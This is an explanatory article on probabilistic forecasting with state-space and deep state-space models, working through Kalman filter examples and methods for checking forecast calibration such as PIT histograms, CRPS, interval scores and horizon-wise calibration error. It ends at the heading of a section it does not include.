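# Probabilistic time-series forecasting with deep state-space models and the calibration of their uncertainty

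## What is a state-space model, and how does it produce a forecast distribution?

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity use or monthly sales. Probabilistic forecasting assigns probabilities to a series' possible future values, whereas a point forecast gives a single number for each future date. State-space models, one of the older methods for doing this, treat the series as noisy measurements of a hidden state that changes over time. Uncertainty about that state carries forward into the forecast. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have been building neural networks into these models to make deep state-space models. Their forecasts are of little use unless the probabilities are right. An interval with a stated 95% chance of containing the outcome should contain it about 95% of the time, a property called calibration.

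*Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines two kinds of forecast for a series with observations $y_1,\dots,y_T$. A point forecast is a single estimate $\hat y_{T+h}$ of the value $h$ steps ahead, where $h$ is the forecast horizon. A probabilistic forecast is the conditional distribution $p(y_{T+h}\mid y_{1:T})$, either for each step separately or for all the steps jointly. A forecaster can use the distribution to compute a point forecast, a quantile, or a prediction interval, which is a range with a stated probability (its nominal level) of containing the future value.

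Planners need the distribution because overestimates and underestimates rarely do equal harm. A retailer who stocks the median forecast of demand will run out about half the time. To run out only one week in twenty, the retailer needs the 95% quantile, the value that demand has a 95% chance of not exceeding, which a point forecast doesn't provide. Besher and colleagues also cite health authorities planning hospital capacity, grid operators balancing supply against demand, and financial risk managers, who care more about the tails of the distribution than its centre.

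### The linear Gaussian model

A state-space model has two parts. The transition moves the hidden state $x_t$ one step forward in time, and the emission turns the state into the observation $y_t$. Both add some randomness. The state, which is never observed directly, might consist of the current level of sales and their growth rate. In a model of weekly patterns from *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues, 2018), it consists of seven numbers, one for each day of the week. The next state depends on the past only through the current state, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment.

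In the linear Gaussian model both parts are linear equations with normally distributed noise. Kitagawa (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter*, writes it in a slightly more general form than this:

$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim \mathcal N(0, Q)$$

$$y_t = H x_t + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal N(0, R)$$

The matrix $F$ is the transition and $H$ the emission. The state noise $v_t$ has covariance $Q$, the observation noise $w_t$ has variance $R$, and the two are independent of each other and of the starting state, which is also Gaussian. In a forecast, a shock to the state persists and affects later observations too, whereas observation noise affects only one measurement.

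### One cycle of the Kalman filter

Filtering means computing the distribution of the current state from the observations so far. In any state-space model this takes two alternating operations. The prediction step averages the transition over everything the previous state might have been, and the update step applies Bayes' theorem to the new observation:

$$p(x_t\mid y_{1:t-1}) = \int p(x_t\mid x_{t-1})\,p(x_{t-1}\mid y_{1:t-1})\,dx_{t-1}$$

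$$p(x_t\mid y_{1:t}) = \frac{p(y_t\mid x_t)\,p(x_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}{p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}$$

The integral has no closed form for most models. It does have one when the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, because a Gaussian distribution stays Gaussian through both steps, and a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely. The Kalman filter, an algorithm Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, tracks these two quantities.

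Suppose the filter has processed the data up to time $t-1$ and holds a mean $\hat x_{t-1|t-1}$ and covariance $V_{t-1|t-1}$ for the state. It first predicts the next state:

$$\hat x_{t|t-1} = F\hat x_{t-1|t-1}, \qquad V_{t|t-1} = F V_{t-1|t-1}F^{\top} + Q$$

The mean moves as the transition dictates, and the state noise adds to the uncertainty. At this point the filter already has a forecast distribution for the next observation. It is Gaussian, with mean $H\hat x_{t|t-1}$ and variance $r_t = H V_{t|t-1}H^{\top} + R$. Then $y_t$ arrives, and the filter corrects itself:

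$$\varepsilon_t = y_t - H\hat x_{t|t-1}, \qquad K_t = V_{t|t-1}H^{\top} r_t^{-1}$$

$$\hat x_{t|t} = \hat x_{t|t-1} + K_t\varepsilon_t, \qquad V_{t|t} = (I - K_tH)V_{t|t-1}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the one-step forecast error and $K_t$ is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the error that goes into the new estimate of the state. If the observation noise is large relative to the uncertainty about the state, the gain is small and a surprising measurement changes the estimate little. If $y_t$ is missing, the filter skips the update and continues predicting.

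In these formulas, the observations affect the means but not the variances, so once a forecaster has fixed $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$, the forecast intervals are exactly as wide after a calm month as after a chaotic one.

Those four quantities usually contain unknown numbers, which the forecaster must estimate. The probability of the whole series is the product of its one-step forecast densities, and the filter has computed every one of them along the way. For a single series of length $N$, Kitagawa gives the exact log-likelihood as

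$$\ell = -\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left\{\log 2\pi + \log r_t + \frac{\varepsilon_t^2}{r_t}\right\}$$

Fitting the model means searching for the parameters that maximise this log-likelihood. Two terms reduce it: $\varepsilon_t^2/r_t$, which is large when outcomes fall far outside the predicted spread, and $\log r_t$, which is large when the predicted spread is wide. Maximum likelihood therefore favours variances that match the size of the errors. This match holds only on average over the data used for fitting, and the model may have the wrong shape, so good intervals on new data are not guaranteed.

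### A worked example

The local-level model is the simplest useful case. Its state is one number, the level of the series, which follows a random walk, $x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t$. Each observation is the level plus noise, $y_t = x_t + w_t$, so $F = H = 1$. In this example, the state noise $v_t$ has variance 1 and the observation noise $w_t$ has variance 2.

With no prior knowledge of the level, the first observation gets a gain of 1, meaning that the filter simply adopts it. The next three gains are 0.6, 0.524 and 0.506, and the sequence soon settles. At the steady value, one cycle must return the predicted variance $P$ to where it began. The update shrinks $P$ to $2P/(P+2)$ and the next prediction adds 1, which gives $P^2 - P - 2 = 0$ and hence $P = 2$. The gain is then $2/(2+2) = 0.5$ and the filtered variance is 1. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and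 the exponential family*, give a general formula for the steady gain, with $q$ as the ratio of state-noise to observation-noise variance:

$$K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

With $q = 0.5$ it also comes to 0.5.

If the predicted level is 100 and the observation is 104, the error is 4. Adding half of that error to the predicted level gives a new estimate of 102. The forecast for the next observation has mean 102 and variance 4, and its 95% interval runs from 98.08 to 105.92.

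To forecast further ahead, the filter repeats the prediction step without updating. The mean stays at 102. The variance of the level starts at 1 and grows by 1 with each step. Observation noise adds 2, so the forecast variance $h$ steps ahead is $1 + h + 2 = 3 + h$. The half-width of the 95% interval is $1.96\sqrt{3 + h}$.

| Horizon $h$ | Variance of the level | Forecast variance | 95% half-width |
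|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.92 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 5.88 |
| 13 | 14 | 16 | 7.84 |

Measurement noise accounts for half of the forecast variance one step ahead. By the thirteenth step, accumulated shocks to the level account for 13 of the 16 units, so the accuracy of the interval depends heavily on the estimate of the state-noise variance. A forecaster who set that variance at 0.5 instead of 1 would make a modest error one step ahead, stating a forecast variance of about 3.3 rather than 4, but at thirteen steps would state about 9.3 rather than 16.

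The steps also depend on one another, since a level that drifts up tomorrow is still up the day after. In the example, the next two observations have variances 4 and 5 and a covariance of 2, so their total has variance 13 and a half-width of 7.07. Treating the two days as independent would give 5.88 and understate the risk to any plan that depends on the total. Joint simulation accounts for this dependence. Rangapuram and colleagues draw a state from the filtered distribution, apply the transition and emission repeatedly to generate one possible future, and then repeat the whole process to generate others. Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues (2019) describe in *GluonTS*, a forecasting software library, how a retailer can add up the sales along each simulated path to get a distribution of total sales.

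All these intervals treat the variances as known, but in practice they are estimated. Kitagawa tested how much this mattered on one simulated series of 500 points by adding the unknown state-noise variance to the hidden state and computing the joint distribution of the trend and the variance. The resulting distribution of the trend was almost identical to the one obtained by plugging in the maximum-likelihood estimate. The difference would probably be larger for a series of 30 points.

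### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA in the same form

Business forecasters used much the same recursion before they had a probability model for it. Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level $L_t$ and revises it by a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the latest error, $L_t = L_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$. This is the steady-state Kalman filter of the local-level model with $\alpha = K$. Donker van Heel and Shephard show that the forecast is a weighted average of past observations with exponentially decaying weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on in the example). According to Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008) in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, such methods date from the 1950s, but the key papers on a framework with a likelihood and prediction intervals appeared in 1997 and 2002.

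That framework is a state-space model with a single source of noise:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\varepsilon_t$$

The same random error disturbs the observation and, scaled by $\alpha$, moves the level $\ell_t$. Forecasters call this family of models ETS, for error, trend and seasonality, the components its members combine in different ways. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, part of an online forecasting textbook, applies the same construction to every smoothing method in its classification. In the more traditional structural models, such as the local-level model, each component has its own noise. The documentation for tsmodels' *tsets package*, an R package for ETS, describes the one-noise and many-noise versions as observationally equivalent.

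*Forecasting Process Details*, a manual for the SAS statistics package, writes simple exponential smoothing as a weighted sum of past errors, in which the latest error has weight 1 and every earlier one has weight $\alpha$. The forecast variance $h$ steps ahead is therefore $\sigma^2\{1 + (h-1)\alpha^2\}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the one-step variance. For the worked example, with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives $3 + h$, as before.

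ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) take another route to a forecast. They difference the series until it is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour no longer changes over time, and then express each value through earlier values and earlier errors. To put one in state-space form, it is enough to make the state hold whatever the equation needs to remember. An autoregression on the last two values, $y_t = \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + v_t$, becomes

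$$\begin{pmatrix} y_t \\ y_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \phi_1 & \phi_2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} y_{t-1} \\ y_{t-2} \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} v_t \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with an emission that reads off the first entry and adds no noise. According to *Gaussian Process State-Space Modeling and Particle Filtering for Time Series Decomposition* (2025), the framework covers autoregressive moving-average models, trend models and seasonal adjustment alike, and one Kalman filter serves them all. Software relies on this: the R package behind *Smooth forecasting with the smooth package in R* (2023) implements both ETS and ARIMA in the single-noise form.

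Exponential smoothing and ARIMA models partly overlap. Simple exponential smoothing is an ARIMA model with one round of differencing and one past error, and according to OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, all linear exponential smoothing models are special cases of ARIMA. The non-linear ones have no ARIMA counterpart, and many ARIMA models have no exponential smoothing counterpart.

### What the classical models lack

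Forecasters normally fit these models to one series at a time. Alexandrov and colleagues call such models local, and call models that share one set of parameters across a whole collection global. A local model of a product that went on sale last week has almost no data to learn from, even if the retailer has records of a thousand similar launches. Rangapuram and colleagues raise this objection and add that, for a large and varied collection, choosing a suitable model and explanatory variables for each series takes a prohibitive amount of labour and computing.

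The other restriction is the form of the equations. The exact Kalman filter needs linear equations and Gaussian noise, although some ETS models are nonlinear because they multiply their components. Without Gaussian noise, the filter is still the best linear estimator of the state if the variances are right, but its 95% intervals may no longer have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Kitagawa simulated a series whose mean jumps from 0 to 1, then to −1, then back to 0. A local-level model with Gaussian state noise turns each jump into a gradual slope, because a Gaussian with a modest variance makes large shocks almost impossible. When Kitagawa replaced the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the estimated level stayed nearly flat between the jumps and moved abruptly near them. The filter then had no closed form, so Kitagawa computed the integrals numerically on a grid.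 The size of the grid grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, and Kitagawa puts the practical limit at about four dimensions, while a seasonal model for hourly data can easily need 24.

### Recurrent networks, and a second meaning of the term

Neural networks can avoid both restrictions. The most relevant type here is the recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time and keeps a vector of numbers as its memory. At each step it computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, u_t; \Phi)$, where $u_t$ is the new input, $f$ is a non-linear function and $\Phi$ stands for the network's weights. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common variant with internal gates that regulate what the memory keeps. Because every series shares the same weights, the network can learn patterns from the whole collection. DeepAR, a well-known forecaster of this kind, takes in past values and outputs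 the parameters of a probability distribution for the next one. As Alexandrov and colleagues explain, it reaches longer horizons by drawing a value, feeding it back in as input and repeating. Rangapuram and colleagues note that deep networks typically need more training data than a structured model, are hard to interpret, and make it difficult to impose assumptions, such as that a trend should be smooth.

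The memory $h_t$ resembles a hidden state, but it is not random. The same inputs always produce the same vector. This difference lies behind a confusion of names, since "state-space model" now has two meanings. Ghojogh, Sepanj and Ghojogh (2026), in *On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models*, set the two side by side. In the older meaning the state is a random quantity about which the Kalman filter maintains a distribution. In the newer one it belongs to a layer of a neural network, such as S4 or Mamba, with the equations

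$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

These layers use the linear equations from above, with an input added and both noise terms removed. Running the recurrence forward gives the state, so it doesn't have to be inferred, and engineers train the matrices by gradient descent like any other weights. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing Mamba under "deterministic state-space models" and Gaussian models under a separate heading. A network built from these layers can still output a forecast distribution, but the randomness must come from another part of the network.

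"Structured state-space layer" is a less ambiguous name for the network component. "State-space model" can then refer to a model with a random hidden state, and "deep state-space model" to such a model when neural networks supply its parameters, transition or emission.

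## How is a forecast distribution checked for calibration?

One outcome is weak evidence about a forecast distribution, since even a perfect 95% interval misses one time in twenty. Checking calibration therefore takes many forecasts and their outcomes. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals. If $[l_n,u_n]$ is the interval of the $n$-th forecast and $y_n$ the outcome, the coverage over $N$ forecasts is

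$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{l_n \le y_n \le u_n\}$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For calibrated intervals this comes close to the nominal level.

In the local-level example of the previous section, the forecast variance $h$ steps ahead was $3+h$. Suppose a forecaster computes the one-step 95% interval, which has a half-width of 3.92, and uses that half-width at every horizon. At horizon 6, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 3, and the interval covers 81% of outcomes. At horizon 13, the standard deviation is 4, and coverage falls to 67%.

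### The probability integral transform

Coverage at a single level can look right even when the distribution has the wrong shape. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) evaluated 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at an American wind farm. A standard autoregressive model's 90% intervals covered 90.4% of the outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%.

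The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks all levels together. It is the value of the forecast's cumulative distribution function $F_t$ at the outcome:

$$p_t = F_t(y_t)$$

An outcome at the forecast median has a PIT of 0.5, and one at the 95% quantile has a PIT of 0.95. If every $F_t$ is continuous and is the true distribution of the outcome, a tenth of the outcomes fall below the predicted 10% quantile, another tenth fall between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. The PIT values are then uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat apart from chance variation.

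If the histogram isn't flat, its shape suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. A U shape, with too many outcomes in the tails, often means that the forecast distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope points to bias. In a histogram with 20 bars, the share of outcomes in the middle 18 is the coverage of the central 90% interval.

The rest of this section uses one example. Outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, $\mathcal N(0,1)$, but the forecast is $\mathcal N(0,0.7^2)$. Its centre is correct and its standard deviation is 30% too small. The forecast's 95% interval runs from −1.37 to 1.37 and covers only 83% of outcomes. In a 20-bar histogram, each bar would hold 5% if the forecast were calibrated. Here the two outermost bars hold 12.5% each and the two middle bars hold 3.5% each.

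Many models produce a set of simulated values instead of a formula for $F_t$. The forecaster can then rank the outcome among these values and plot the ranks. Count data require another adjustment because $F_t$ rises in jumps at whole numbers. A randomised PIT draws a value uniformly within the jump at the observed count, which restores the flat histogram for a correct forecast.

### The reliability diagram

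A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. For quantile forecasts, the horizontal axis shows the level $\tau$ and the vertical axis shows the share of outcomes at or below the predicted $\tau$-quantile. The points of a calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal. The curve through the points is the cumulative form of the PIT histogram. In the running example, 18.5% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10% quantile and 81.5% below the predicted 90% quantile, so the curve starts above the diagonal, crosses it at the median and ends below it. If the axes instead show the nominal level and coverage of central intervals, the curve for the same forecast lies below the diagonal throughout.

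Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a common one-number summary of the diagram, the probabilistic calibration error (PCE). It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal over a set of levels, in their case the nine from 0.1 to 0.9:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{y_n\le \hat q_{n,\tau_q}\}-\tau_q\right|$$

Here $\hat q_{n,\tau_q}$ is the predicted quantile at level $\tau_q$. The worst possible value on these levels is 0.5, and Adler and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that models below 0.05 are much better calibrated than models above 0.15. The running example scores 0.055, close to the lower threshold, even though observations fall outside its 95% intervals more than three times as often as they should. Because the nine levels stop at 10% and 90%, the summary barely measures calibration in the far tails.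 Forecasters who depend on the tails need to add levels there.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Gneiting and colleagues showed this in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, they drew a number $\mu_t$ from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, representing everything a forecaster could know at the time, and then drew the outcome from $\mathcal N(\mu_t,1)$. An ideal forecaster knew $\mu_t$ and stated $\mathcal N(\mu_t,1)$. A "climatological" forecaster ignored $\mu_t$ and always stated $\mathcal N(0,2)$, the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both PIT histograms were essentially flat, and the 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively. However, the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with a width of 3.29 compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

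"Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness" (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) argues that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is the concentration of the forecast distributions, and it depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. The average width of the prediction intervals measures sharpness well enough when the widths vary little. When they vary more, the paper recommends box plots of the widths.

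Calibration has to come before sharpness, because anyone can make a forecast sharper by understating the uncertainty. A flat PIT histogram, however, establishes only a weak kind of calibration. Another forecaster in the simulation chose at random among three faulty distributions, with a mean half a unit too high, a mean half a unit too low, or a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast was wrong, but the faults cancelled almost completely and the histogram looked flat. The paper presents the idea that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one as a conjecture. It also gives a counterexample for the weak kind of calibration, in which the forecasts pass the test but are, on average, narrower than the true distributions.

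### Scores that combine the two

A scoring rule makes forecasters easier to rank by assigning a single numerical penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true distribution. Three proper scores are the most common in the forecasting literature.

The quantile loss rates one predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$:

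$$\rho_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y\le q\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.95$, an outcome one unit above the forecast quantile $q$ incurs 19 times the loss of an outcome one unit below it. The expected loss changes with $q$ at the rate $G(q)-\tau$, where $G$ is the true distribution function, so it is smallest at the true quantile, where $G(q)=\tau$.

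The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, rates the whole distribution. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give it in two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz = \mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|$$

In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, so the score is easy to estimate from simulated values. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second term lowers the score according to the forecast's own spread. Without it, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on a single value. The CRPS has the same unit as the data, reduces to the absolute error for a point forecast, and equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels.

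The interval score rates a central interval $[l,u]$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}$$

For a 95% interval, the factor $2/\alpha$ is 40, so an outcome one unit outside the interval adds as much to the interval score as 40 units of width. The score is $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends.

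All three scores mix calibration with sharpness. In the interval score the mixture is plain, since the width is one term and the penalty for misses the other. For the CRPS, the results of Gneiting and Raftery imply a split of the expected score into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)=\int G(z)\{1-G(z)\}\,dz+\int\{F(z)-G(z)\}^2dz$$

If $G$ is the distribution of the outcome given what the forecaster knows, the first part measures the remaining uncertainty in the outcome, which the forecaster can reduce only with more information. The second part measures the mismatch between the forecast and $G$. The quantile loss has the same structure at a single quantile level. Even at the true quantile, the expected loss is positive and grows with the spread of the outcomes.

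The running example shows how unequal the parts can be. When the forecast is $\mathcal N(0,s^2)$ and the outcome $\mathcal N(0,1)$, the second form of the CRPS gives an expected score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}$$

which is 0.564 for the correct $s=1$ and 0.579 for $s=0.7$. The score worsens by under 3% while the coverage of the 95% interval drops from 95% to 83%. The table adds the climatological forecaster, on the assumption that the other two know $\mu_t$ and centre their forecasts on it.

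| Expected value | Ideal, $\mathcal N(\mu_t,1)$ | Too narrow, $\mathcal N(\mu_t,0.7^2)$ | Climatological, $\mathcal N(0,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% interval | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| Width of 95% interval | 3.92 | 2.74 | 5.54 |
| Quantile loss at 0.95 | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.146 |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.579 | 0.798 |
| Interval score at 95% | 4.68 | 5.86 | 6.61 |

The overconfident forecaster beats the calibrated but uninformed one on every score. That ranking is defensible because knowing $\mu_t$ improves a forecast a great deal, but it means that a good CRPS is not evidence of calibration. A calibrated forecaster whose distributions were only 2.6% wider than the ideal ones would also have a CRPS of 0.579. The 95% interval score is far more sensitive to overconfidence and rises by 25%, because it concentrates on the tails, whereas the CRPS averages over all levels.

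The same thing happens with real data. On a set of glucose readings, Adler and colleagues found that a weighted quantile loss, a common stand-in for the CRPS, closely tracked the accuracy of the point forecasts. Judged by that loss, an ARIMA model would have appeared to be the best calibrated, but by the PCE it was not. They therefore report calibration error and interval width separately.

### Calibration error across horizons

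A forecaster who predicts 48 steps at a time has 48 sets of intervals to check, and there are several ways to combine them. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a November 2026 study of pretrained forecasting models (models trained on many unrelated series and applied to new ones without retraining), defines three calibration errors of increasing strictness. Write $\hat q_{h,\tau}$ for the predicted $\tau$-quantile at horizon $h$ and $p_h(\tau)=P(Y_h\le\hat q_{h,\tau})$ for the probability that the outcome falls at or below it. With $H$ horizons and $Q$ levels, the pooled error averages over horizons before it compares the result with the nominal level:

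$$\mathrm{PCE_{pool}}=\frac1Q\sum_{q}\left|\frac1H\sum_{h}p_h(\tau_q)-\tau_q\right|$$

The horizon-averaged error makes the comparison at each horizon and then averages:

$$\mathrm{PCE_{avg}}=\frac{1}{QH}\sum_{q}\sum_{h}\big|p_h(\tau_q)-\tau_q\big|$$

The quantile-conditioned error goes further and makes the comparison separately for each value that the predicted quantile takes:

$$\mathrm{QCE_{avg}}=\frac{1}{QH}\sum_{q}\sum_{h}\mathbb E\,\Big|P\big(Y_h\le\hat q_{h,\tau_q}\,\big|\,\hat q_{h,\tau_q}\big)-\tau_q\Big|$$

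To have a small error by this last measure, a model must be right on the occasions when it predicts a high quantile and also on those when it predicts a low one. With $\mathrm{QCE_{max}}$ as the quantile-conditioned error at the worst horizon, the study proves that

$$\mathrm{PCE_{pool}}\le\mathrm{PCE_{avg}}\le\mathrm{QCE_{avg}}\le\mathrm{QCE_{max}}$$

The proof uses the fact that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Pooling horizons lets excess coverage at one offset a shortfall at another, and taking the absolute value at each horizon before averaging prevents this. Within a horizon, $p_h(\tau)$ is the average of the conditional probabilities over all predicted values, so conditioning on the predicted value prevents the same cancellation between high and low predictions. The last inequality holds because an average cannot exceed a maximum.

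The local-level example shows the first kind of cancellation. Intervals with a fixed half-width of 6.32 cover the intended 95% of outcomes when pooled over horizons 1 to 13, but they cover 99.8% at the first step and 89% at the thirteenth. The study reports a much larger case, in which the pretrained model Moirai-Small forecast hourly traffic speeds over 48 horizons. Its pooled error was almost perfect at 0.008, but its horizon-averaged error was 0.098, and individual coverage errors reached 38 percentage points depending on the hour of the day. The same model showed the second kind of cancellation on air-pollution data. Outcomes fell below its predicted 10% quantile 2% of the time when that quantile was in the lowest fifth of its predicted values and 26% of the time when it was in the highest fifth.

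Even the strictest of these errors does not measure sharpness. All four are zero for the climatological forecaster, because it always predicts the same quantiles and conditioning on them changes nothing.

Coverage error can also be misleading when outcomes often take exactly the same value. Solar output at night is always zero, so every quantile of a perfect forecast is zero and every outcome counts as at or below it. The perfect forecast therefore has a coverage error of $1-\tau$ at each level $\tau$. The study flags such series and handles them separately.

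### Sampling error and dependent forecasts

Measured coverage is only a rough estimate of true coverage when there are few forecasts. If the true coverage is $c$ and the $N$ forecasts are independent, the standard error of the measured coverage is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/N}$. For $c=0.95$, that is 4.9 percentage points with 20 forecasts, 1.5 with 200 and 0.5 with 2,000. A calibrated 95% interval will miss three or more of 20 outcomes about 8% of the time, so a measured coverage of 85% on 20 forecasts is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

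LeDuc (2026), in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, measured how hard it is to detect a real fault. A Kalman filter tracked a simulated mass on a spring, but the filter's equations left out a non-linear component of the spring. LeDuc built reliability curves from 20, 200 and 2,000 observations and applied a Bayesian test for miscalibration. At a medium strength of the non-linearity, the test found strong evidence of the fault in 9% of repetitions with 20 observations, 64% with 200 and 98% with 2,000. With the non-linearity switched off, the test raised one false alarm in 1,000 repetitions with 20 observations and none with 200 or 2,000.

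LeDuc took observations 100 time steps apart to make them roughly independent. Forecast evaluations can seldom do this. They usually move a window along the series one step at a time and forecast from each position, so neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same future time steps. Gneiting and colleagues note that even a perfect forecaster's PIT values for $k$-step-ahead forecasts may depend on each other when they are fewer than $k$ steps apart. A single large shock can also push many consecutive outcomes outside their intervals. If $r_j$ is the correlation between misses $j$ steps apart, the variance of measured coverage is about $1+2\sum_j r_j$ times what it would be if misses were independent.

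In the local-level model, the errors of 13-step forecasts made on consecutive dates have a correlation of 13/16, and the correlation falls to zero once the dates are 13 steps apart. For the 95% interval, this correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated coverage by nearly 5. Two hundred consecutive forecasts therefore give about as precise an estimate as 40 independent ones, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points instead of 1.5.

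The usual remedy is to resample the data in pieces large enough to preserve the dependence. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, resamples blocks of eight consecutive weeks. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* resamples whole series, which allows any dependence within a series but assumes different series are independent. Such tests matter more for the stricter calibration errors than for plain coverage, because taking absolute values turns chance variation in either direction into apparent error. On data sets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, the quantile-conditioned error exceeded the horizon-averaged error by 0.063 on average, and 0.043 of that was noise by the study's estimate.

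### Calibration of several values together

Every check so far concerns one future value at a time. Joint calibration also requires the forecast to be right about combinations of values, such as a total over several days or regions. A forecast can lack joint calibration even when its distribution for each single value is perfect. In the local-level example, if a forecaster treats the next two days as independent, the 95% interval for each day still covers 95% of outcomes, but the 95% interval for the two-day total covers only 90%.

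Huang's model forecasts next week's disease cases in each of Japan's 47 prefectures. A neural network supplies the mean and dispersion of a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for irregular counts. The model treats the prefectures as independent given the past. Its syphilis forecasts for 2012 to 2024 were well calibrated for individual prefectures. The distribution of the randomised PIT values one week ahead differed from the uniform by at most 0.011, and the average predicted probability of a week without cases was 0.456, against an observed frequency of 0.451. The 95% intervals for prefectures covered 98% of outcomes, mainly because an interval of whole numbers usually has to contain somewhat more than its nominal probability. For the national total, however, the 95% interval contained the outcome in 83% of weeks.

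Huang traces the shortfall to two causes. The first is public holidays, when reporting drops in all prefectures at once. The national interval covered 41% of the 63 weeks with holidays and 87% of the others. The second cause, which explains the shortfall in those other weeks, is a weak correlation between the prefectures' forecast errors. The average correlation was only 0.01 to 0.03 across the four diseases, too small to notice in any one pair of prefectures, but its effect adds up over 1,081 pairs. If all 47 errors had the same variance and a common correlation $r$, the variance of their total would be $1+46r$ times its value under independence, or 1.5 to 2.4 times for these correlations. The measured ratios outside the holiday weeks ranged from 1.3 to 3.2.

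*Normalizing Kalman Filters for Multivariate Time Series Analysis* (de Bézenac, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2020) points out that deep forecasters which learn from many series together often still treat them as independent. Two scores are in use for forecasts that do model the dependence. One, CRPS-Sum, adds up all the series at each time step and computes the CRPS of the forecast for that sum, usually dividing the result by the size of the observed sums to remove the unit. It would detect a fault like the one in the national syphilis totals, but it misses errors that leave the sum unchanged. A forecast that is ten cases too high in one region and ten too low in another gets the same CRPS-Sum as one that is right in both.

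The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced as a generalisation of the CRPS, compares whole vectors. In its usual form it is

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

where $y$ is the vector of outcomes, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the joint forecast, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary distance. It is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution attains the minimum, including its correlations. But it mixes calibration with sharpness just as the CRPS does, and errors in the dependence may hardly affect it. For the two-day example, the expected energy score is 1.854 with the correct joint distribution and 1.867 when the forecaster treats the days as independent, a difference of 0.7%. Someone whose plans depend on a total does better to compute the PIT and the coverage of that total directly.

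## How can a neural network be added while the Kalman filter stays exact?

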